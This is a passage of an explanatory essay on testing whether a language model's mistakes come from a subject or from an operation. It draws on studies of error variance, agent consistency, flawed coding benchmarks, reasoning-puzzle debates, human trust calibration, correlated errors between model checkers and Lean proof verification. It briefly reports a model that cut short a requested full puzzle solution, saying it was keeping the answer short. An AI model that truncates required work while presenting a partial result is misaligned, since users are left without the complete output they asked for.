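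Suppose a model's score on each task is the sum of its general ability, which has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a remainder, which is independent for each task and has a standard deviation of 5. Scores on any two tasks then have a correlation of 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8. If the remainders follow a bell curve, a given model's remainders on two tasks will still differ by more than 10 points about one time in six. Tasks can also have very different averages, which makes a model's scores more uneven without affecting the correlation.

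The correlation depends on which models are in the comparison. If the team considers only leading models, whose general ability might have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation in this example falls to 2² / (2² + 5²), or about 0.14. So a test that easily separates weak models from strong ones may not help much in choosing between two strong ones.

Switching to a much better model would probably improve both the team's medical notes and its economics notes. But if the current model does worse in medicine than its overall ability would suggest, that is much weaker evidence about its work in economics. Boglioni and colleagues found that such a shortfall sometimes carries over and sometimes reverses, so the team would need a reason to expect it to carry over, such as an operation that both kinds of notes require.

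### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The essay's other claim, that errors come at random times, is about what happens when a model receives the same request again. Hägele and colleagues measured bias (the repeatable part of the error) and variance (the part that changes) in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety.

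The share of error due to variance grew with the length of reasoning, which might have been because harder questions take longer. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Errors were less consistent in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar in the two groups. The researchers saw the same pattern when they split runs of the software tasks by number of actions.

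Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a larger share of the remaining error was repeatable. On the hardest questions, a larger share was variable, though that trend was noisy. A user who moves to a larger model may therefore see fewer mistakes on difficult work but find the remaining ones harder to predict.

These results partly support Schneier and Sanders, since much of the error changed between runs. But the results may overstate how random errors would look to a user with a fixed prompt template. On the science and general-knowledge tests, each run's prompt included a different random set of worked examples. Some of the variance could have come from those examples, which the user would keep the same.

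The distinction between bias and variance matters because combining several answers reduces only the variance. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times, in slightly different ways, and combining the responses. Hägele and colleagues tested a version of this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so a group of ten had about a tenth of the original variance, but bias did not change.

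The team could have its model write each medical note five times and accept the risk figure that appears most often. If the slip occurs independently in 30% of runs, most of the five notes will contain it about 16% of the time. With eleven runs, this falls to about 8%. But if a trial triggers the slip in 60% of runs, taking a majority of five raises the chance of a wrong figure to 68%. If the trial triggers it every time, all five notes will agree on the wrong number, and their agreement may make the team more confident in it.

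Only repeatable errors help a team predict where the next error will occur. If the same trials produce bad notes every time, the team can look for what those trials have in common and check other trials that share it. If every note is equally likely to be bad, the team can estimate how many of the next ten will be bad, but not which ones.

### Consistency in agents

An average success rate hides this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and scored the consistency of the outcomes. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the score is

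consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on a task gets 0.64, and one that succeeds in 70% gets 0.16. A high score can mean reliable failure as well as reliable success. The score tends to be too high when there are few runs. Over five runs, an agent with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

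Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. Besides consistency, they measured how well agents coped with rewording and tool failures, and whether an agent's confidence matched its success. Accuracy improved considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with little difference between the leading developers. They say consistency and the match between confidence and success most need work.

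Another measure, described in the survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), is how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task without leaving damage behind. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. The first always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it passes all eight of eight attempts on 90% of tasks. Its user can learn which tasks not to give it. The second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt, so it passes all eight attempts on only 43% of tasks (0.9⁸). No group of tasks is safe for its user to leave unchecked, even with a long record of its past failures.

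## Tests that tell a topic-specific failure from a general one

A list of past failures rarely shows whether the subject or the operation caused them, because the two tend to go together. Medical notes require converting risks more often than economics notes do, so a fault in converting risks will look like a fault in medicine. The team must first confirm that the model made an error. It can then vary the subject and the operation one at a time and see whether the error rate changes.

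### Confirming the error

The reviewer should calculate each absolute reduction herself from the patient counts in the three trials. She should also read the request that produced each note. If the request was misleading, or the figure she checked against was wrong, the model may not be at fault.

Professional test-makers get this wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked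 for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests required fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3, one of its reasoning models, had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs. A test that rejects correct code makes models fail, so a sample of frequent failures will contain an unusually high share of such tests. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. If 5% of those were also flawed, the total would be about 100 problems, or 20%.

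Even 16.4% matters when models score near the top of the scale. A model that solved every other problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests might therefore have caused most of the top model's remaining failures. Some of the successes were suspect as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. The material was probably in its training data.

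OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the percentages do refer to all 731 public tasks. One review, by software agents and a researcher, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate one by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least 10% of the set must be broken tasks that those models passed. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The team should therefore recheck some of the notes that passed, as well as the three that failed.

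### Repeating the run

The next step is to give the model the same request several times, each in a new conversation. If the slip appears in every run, something in the request or the trial is triggering it. If it appears in only some runs, the team must compare error rates in the later tests instead of single outputs. If it never comes back, the cause may have been the original conversation, a serving fault or chance, and the team should check other notes from that conversation and that day before testing other subjects.

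Five runs are too few, because an error that occurs in 30% of runs has about a 17% chance of not appearing in any of the five. With ten runs, that chance falls to 3%. Testing a variety of notes is also necessary, because thirty runs on one trial give the error rate only for that trial, and the rate for other medical notes may be very different.

### Changing the subject and the operation

The main test uses notes on two subjects, medicine and economics, with and without figures to convert, which gives four kinds of note. A medical note with figures to convert might report that relapses fell from 40 in 100 patients to 30 in 100, and the matching economics note that late loan repayments fell from 40 in 100 firms to 30 in 100. The numbers are the same so that the arithmetic is equally hard in both subjects. The notes that need no conversion might report the average length of a hospital stay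 and average wages. The team should use the same template and model version for all four kinds, start a new conversation for each note, and mix up the order so that a temporary server problem doesn't affect only one kind.

Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Share of notes with an error | Medicine | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Note converts a risk or rate | 30% | 28% |
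| Note converts nothing | 2% | 2% |

Changing the operation makes a difference of 28 percentage points in medicine and 26 in economics, compared with at most two for changing the subject, so the failure depends on the operation. The team should doubt any note that converts a risk or a rate, including the engineering notes it hasn't tested, but it has no special reason to doubt a history of vaccination campaigns.

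If the team had compared the two subjects without separating the operations, it would have wrongly concluded that the fault was specific to medicine. Suppose nine in ten of its medical notes convert a risk, but only one in ten of its economics notes convert a rate. The overall error rates would then be 27% in medicine and 4.6% in economics. Checking more economics notes wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. A reviewer who happened to open 50 without conversions would expect to find one error, and might clear all the economics notes, including those with conversions, which have a 28% error rate.

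Other results would point to other causes.

| Where the error rate is high | What this supports |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of note with conversions | A fault in the operation, whatever the subject |
| Both kinds of medical note | A fault in the subject, such as missing knowledge |
| Only medical notes with conversions | A fault that needs both, such as a misleading phrase common in trial reports |
| All four kinds | A general fault, or one in something they share, such as the template |

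CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 used part of this design, since it varied the subject but not the coding tasks.

The number of notes the team needs depends on the size of the difference it is looking for. It could set a simple rule in advance, such as calling one of the four groups faulty if it contains at least a certain number of errors. With the invented error rates, the chance of judging all four groups correctly would be:

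| Notes in each group | Errors needed to call a group faulty | Chance that all four judgements are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 3 | 90% |
| 30 | 4 | 97% |

Thirty notes per group, or 120 in all, would be enough here, but smaller differences require far more. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the team would need about 140 notes in each of two groups to distinguish error rates of 10% and 2%, and about 8,000 in each to distinguish 30% from 28%. The team can skip the second comparison because it would treat the notes the same way whatever the result.

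The reviewer must also be equally good at spotting errors in both subjects. If she caught every error in medicine but only a quarter of those in economics, she would record error rates of 30% and 7%, and the fault would again look specific to medicine. The team can check for this by planting a few known errors in both sets.

### Changing the wording and format

Once tests show that the model fails at an operation rather than on a topic, the team can vary the request to find out which part of the operation goes wrong. It could ask how many fewer patients in 100 relapsed instead of asking for the "absolute risk reduction", supply the results as a table of patient counts instead of a ratio, or ask for only that figure instead of a whole note.

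If the first change removes the slip, the model was probably misreading the phrase, and notes requested without that phrase are safer. If the table removes it, the risk is mainly in notes whose sources report ratios. If the slip remains after every change, the wording is less likely to be the cause, and the problem probably affects a wider range of notes. The team should try each change separately and include some notes the model originally got right, since new wording can also cause errors.

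### Allowing tools

A model with a calculator, or with permission to write and run code, no longer has to do the arithmetic. If its errors disappear, it probably knew what to calculate but couldn't do it reliably. If they remain, it was probably calculating the wrong thing. The medical slip looks like the second kind of error, since a calculator would also give 25% and the note would still be wrong.

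Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a task that isolates this effect. The model has to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, it receives the terms that come before the missing one, along with new examples labelled 0 or 1:

label = (combined value of the known terms) XOR (value of the next term)

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the model can cancel out the known terms and work out the next one from what is left. The formulas are random, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training, and it needs both the earlier terms and the new examples to do better than guessing.

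As the number of known terms grew, the chance that a model would find the next one collapsed, in small and frontier models alike. Koplow and colleagues saw no such collapse when the models could write and run code. The request contained all the necessary information, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. The models had trouble carrying out a long calculation in their own text, which could happen in any subject.

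A tool may also help by showing a model its mistakes. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares models' direct answers to logic puzzles with their results when they can make moves, check the board for broken rules and correct themselves. Models that were weak at answering directly gained up to 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles, a gain of only four puzzles that could be luck. A large gain suggests that a model can fix its errors once it sees them, so a checking step might make its other work safer too.

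### Trying other models and looking inside

The team can run its four kinds of note on an earlier version of the model and on a model from another developer. If the fault began with the latest version, notes written before the change are safer. If only one developer's models fail, the cause is probably in how that company trains or runs them. If every model fails in the same way, the team should first suspect its own request and answer key, since a test that requires a function name missing from the request will reject nearly every otherwise correct solution. But models can also share a real fault, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

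When a model's weights are public, outside researchers can also look for an internal feature linked to the medical slips and weaken it, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. If this removes the slips in the economics notes as well as the medical ones, the two kinds of slip have a common cause. Finding that a feature is active in both kinds of note is weaker evidence, because the feature might respond to any percentage, right or wrong.

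A simpler method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its input. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, measured how surprising each word was to a model, as −log₂ of the word's probability. They used this and related measures to predict, before the model answered, which sentences containing idioms, metaphors and similar expressions it would misread. Their predictions beat simpler ones based on overall probability, especially for small models. The team might use unusually surprising words in a request to decide which phrases to change first, though nobody has shown the method works for misstated risks.

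### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models can't really reason. The argument that followed involved several of these tests. The researchers gave models four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

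Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to reason for less time, despite having plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. They suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

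Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had failed at an impossible task. The Tower of Hanoi test required them to list every move, and in another person's replication a model stopped partway, writing that it was keeping the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials to give firm figures.

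Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The Apple researchers have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, but they point out that their models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. His case on output limits is weaker. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the limit would matter only from about 12 or 13 disks, and argues that the models cut their answers short before reaching it. That doesn't explain their wrong moves, the first of which typically came at around move 40 with eight disks.

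Small chances of error on each move can add up to a high rate of failure on a long puzzle, without any sudden limit on reasoning. If every move had the same chance of error, and half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, each move would be right about 98.3% of the time, and all 255 moves would be right in about 1% of attempts. But the same accuracy would give a success rate of only 58% with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. So its accuracy on each move must also have fallen as the puzzle grew.

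By asking for a program, Lawsen changed the task. A model can be good at writing a well-known program and bad at carrying out its steps by hand, or the reverse. The Apple researchers did not allow tools because they wanted to know whether a model could follow the steps itself.

Later experiments still had models work through the puzzles by hand, but removed other possible causes of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, in ten trials at each size. It still broke down at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat that held three. Larger puzzles weren't always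 harder, and varying only the number of pairs wouldn't have shown this.

Keeping track of the disks might also have been the problem. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had software track the disks while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 chose one move at a time. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often repeated moves in loops. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and apparently without the models' reasoning modes. They also showed each model all its earlier moves, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

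*LEAD* (2026) avoids this last problem in one setting by giving the model only the current position of the disks. The model has to give both its next move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good one recorded wrongly. The team could do something similar with its medical notes by having the model state which quantity it is reporting, its formula, and the result.

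Together, these experiments support a narrower conclusion than Apple's title suggests. The models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, even well-known ones, without tools. That would be a reason to doubt a table of 300 figures, on any subject, that such a model had worked out without tools. It would be a much weaker reason to doubt a paragraph the model had written about one trial, or a program that someone had run and tested.

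### Searching for weak spots automatically

The team can test only the causes it thinks of. A search program like the one that Huang and colleagues built may find others. At each branch of the search, their program goes to the area with the highest score:

score = failure rate so far + β√(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of tests in the whole branch, *n* is the number in this area, and β sets how much the program favours areas it has tested little. Suppose β is 0.5 and a branch has had 12 tests. An area with six failures in ten tests scores 0.85, and one with one failure in two tests scores 1.06, so the program tests the second area next even though its failure rate is lower.

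Faulty questions can easily mislead such a search. If a program writes questions and gives 3% of them a wrong answer, and the model being tested actually errs on 2%, about 60% of the apparent failures are the program's mistakes. Huang and colleagues guard against this by using only questions with checkable answers, so they can't look for failures in open-ended work.

The program then has to describe what the failures in a group have in common, and it may describe a pattern that isn't there. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues show the describing model typical failures from each group, along with failures at the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. A description such as "weak on medicine" is less convincing if the nearest success is also about medicine.

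Models are only moderately good at describing failures. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the most important problem in each of 297 faulty outputs that people had already analysed. The strongest models, including GPT-4o, agreed with the human explanation about two-thirds of the time. Another model judged whether the explanations matched. On a smaller sample, similar models agreed with a human judge in 85% to 90% of cases. The study left out examples with several problems or an apparently wrong reference answer, so ordinary failures may be harder to explain. The prompt also assumed that every output had a problem, so a model could invent one when the real fault is in the test.

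A program that checks enough descriptions will also find some that fit by chance, as can happen when a team compares many topics. If it checked 200 features, such as "mentions children", with 20 notes for each and a true error rate of 5% throughout, about three features would have an observed error rate of 20% or more. The team should test any pattern it plans to act on with new notes, some that have the feature and some that are otherwise similar but lack it. A pattern that arose by chance would have less than a 2% probability of reaching 20% again in 20 new notes with the feature.

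## How well people and machines catch the next error

Few users run tests like these. Most form an impression of a model from the answers they happen to have seen, and use that impression to decide what else to check. They can miss an error because they don't check the work that contains it, or because they check that work and don't notice the error.

### How people decide what to distrust

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about where a language model would succeed. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard tests, which covered academic subjects, law and business, and included puzzles designed to be hard for models.

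Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate. To find pairs that would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the responses they had already collected and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after seeing a right one.

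Participants seem to have relied partly on subject. The researchers tested how well various predictors could distinguish pairs of questions that had changed people's minds from pairs that had not. A predictor given only whether the model's earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised the figure to 69%, and BERT, given the text of both questions, reached 81%. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about metabolism. If the team's clients think the same way, three bad medical notes will make them doubt the note on vaccination campaigns but not the one on unemployment, and they will check the wrong note if the model's problem is confusing ratios with differences.

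People may be better at judging other people than at judging models. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were quite good at predicting whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at predicting this for a model. The article gives no figures for the comparison. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to models not showing the patterns of expertise that people do.

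A more capable model can therefore be riskier to rely on. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries both might give the first model only arithmetic and the second all three kinds of question. If the second gets equal numbers of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first will make no mistakes.

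To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is a person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer. The weight α is how many times worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. Someone with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores over many pairs of questions and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The table compares GPT-4 with Alpaca, a much smaller model.

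| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and 90%, and the worst at 99%. But the difference at 99% is small, and chance might explain some of it, because the researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions. They also used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs instead of asking people again. All eight models are now obsolete, and the researchers expected people's judgements to change as they got used to models.

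The scores at 99% also show that people trusted every model too much. At that setting, a score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The results imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. In one case, people saw Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of football players as they swapped places, and became more confident about an almost identical question, which the model got wrong.

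Older research on simpler systems found that people trusted them too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

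Distrust of one system can spread to others. In *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022), people who learned that an algorithm had made an error in a government service expected another algorithm to fail too, and they generalised more than people who learned of an error by a human official. In a simulated flight task (Keller and Rice, 2010), participants who monitored several gauges with automated aids treated a perfectly reliable aid much like an unreliable one beside it.

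Both kinds of mistake could happen in the same team. After three bad notes, one client might cancel every note the model writes, while another, who has read five good notes on economics, might stop checking that subject. Neither decision would be based on why the model failed. If the first client also distrusted other companies' models, she would have some reason to, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

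### What human reviewers miss

In ordinary work, it is hard to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, because nobody has a list of the ones she missed. A second, more thorough check can reveal some of them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes such a check. Mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search each file for mistakes, and Claude went through the files twice.

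The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22%), and the researchers confirmed and fixed them. In seven other cases, the published theorem was itself false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Nobody has found another mistranslation since the researchers released the collection.

The 22% is the share of translations that still contained a mistake after review, not the share of mistakes that reviewers missed. If the human reviewers had fixed 44 other faulty translations, counting repeats, their detection rate would be 80%. If they had fixed 11, it would be 50%. To measure a reviewer's detection rate, a team therefore has to record the mistakes she catches as well as those she misses.

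It can also compare two reviewers who read the same notes separately. Suppose the notes contain 100 errors, and each reviewer catches 80. If they work independently, the second will catch 80% of the errors the first caught, or 64. The team doesn't know that there are 100 errors, but it can estimate the total:

estimated errors = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

This gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. The reviewers have found 96 between them, so the team would conclude that about four remain.

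The formula underestimates how many errors remain if both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each still catches 80 of the 100 errors, but the second misses 60% of the 20 that got past the first. The second then catches 8 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80, so the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. The reviewers have found 88 different errors, so the team would think that one remained when there were 12. If the reviewers' misses overlapped more, the formula would predict fewer remaining errors even though more remained.

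### Checkers that share mistakes

The same arithmetic applies when one model checks another's work. If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and miss errors independently, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed, together they miss 12%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

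Choosing a checker from another company helps only a little. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with only about two percentage points more agreement on wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than five points more agreement, and agreement rose further when both models were accurate. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the models are related.

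These figures aren't detection rates, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a checking model answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. An error then gets through only if the checker is also wrong and makes the same mistake:

share of errors missed = chance the checker is also wrong × chance it gives the same wrong answer

If the checker is wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the errors. If they agreed at the chance level of 33%, it would miss about 17%.

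Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's and found, as expected, that each grader overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also tended to underrate more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Graders overrated weaker models especially strongly when those models came from the same company or family. A team that uses a model to estimate the error rate in its notes should therefore compare some of the model's verdicts with a careful human check before trusting the estimate.

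Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models had chosen wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Some of those questions may have wrong answer keys.

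In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

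The other models can still be useful if the team looks for disagreement instead of counting votes. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. If a lawyer had correctly settled every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% of the final answers would have been wrong, though that might have meant settling many questions. For the medical notes, the team could have a second model calculate the risk reduction from the trial without seeing the note, then send any mismatch to the reviewer. This check would miss the error if both models read "risk reduction" as a relative figure.

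### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a program that doesn't share a language model's tendencies. Someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. A model can't get a bad step past Lean by explaining it well. A proof with a gap compiles only if its author marks the gap with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

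OpenAI provided a large test of this approach on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions.

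The number of problems matters because readers don't see most of the failures. If the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for just 1% of the problems it could not solve, 4,000 problems would yield about 37 wrong results, or one in ten of the 372 families. A reader who sees only the published families might think a 1% chance of a convincing wrong proof means that 1% of those families are wrong. A Lean check would catch all 37 errors if someone had translated the statements into Lean correctly.

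Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first errors. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, with changes including repaired proofs, corrected claims and an updated citation. The sign error would not have affected a paper in the same field that didn't use the faulty construction.

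Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts. It still puts the number of withdrawals at three and adds that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose faults invalidated their conclusions.

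OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts in the first two days, or 2.4% of the release. That figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because some of the revisions were minor and people have examined only part of the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean versions, which make up more than half of the total.

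Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have given readers a better place to start, since the proofs in Lean have no logical gaps. Readers would still have had to check whether the statements in Lean matched those in the manuscripts.

### Whether the computer checked the right statement

One of the manuscripts claims that a certain kind of two-dimensional simplicial complex exists. A simplicial complex is a shape built from points, line segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and a two-dimensional one contains nothing beyond triangles. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Lean version leaves out the requirement that the complex be two-dimensional. The Lean proof is correct, but it establishes a weaker claim, because an object with three or more dimensions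 could satisfy it.

OpenAI disclosed the missing condition in its own notes on the manuscript. But when Shen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the project with access to all its files, the model reported that the two statements matched. Its review focused on details of the proof. The missing condition was also easy to overlook because the main theorem in the file is a single line that refers to a definition elsewhere, and a reviewer has to follow that definition to others to understand the theorem.

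*Paper2Lean* (2026) estimates how common such mismatches are. An AI system translated 494 definitions, theorems and other items from 20 papers into Lean, and produced proofs that Lean accepted with no gaps. Four experts in mathematical optimization then compared the Lean statements with the papers and found that 21 (4.3%) did not match, or about one per paper. Changes during the proof stage can cause mismatches. For example, a system that can't prove a theorem may add an assumption the paper never made to get the proof to work.

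People who write Lean statements by hand make mistakes too. According to the study of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, the maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formalised statements, had accepted 511 fixes for mistranslations by October 2026. If each fix concerned a different statement, the fixes affected 14% of the collection.

Because a person may not have time to compare hundreds of statements with their sources, researchers have tested whether models can do it. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 197 examples from real Lean projects, of which 110 did not match their sources. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, judging 82.7% of the examples correctly. Its two published scores imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches (84%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 correct statements.

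At the same rates, the model would catch about 18 of the 21 mismatches among the 494 items in *Paper2Lean* and raise about 87 false alarms. An expert would then have to examine about 105 items instead of 494, but she would never see the three mismatches the model missed.

The true detection rate may be lower. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels, and a person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure. If both OpenAI models confidently overlooked the same mismatch, the test would count the miss as a correct answer. Astra's review of the two-dimensional complex suggests that such cases exist, and Kim and colleagues found that models tend to score too high when another model from the same company grades them.

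### A correct Lean proof beside a wrong written one

Even when the statement matches, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a false proof they wrote for a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

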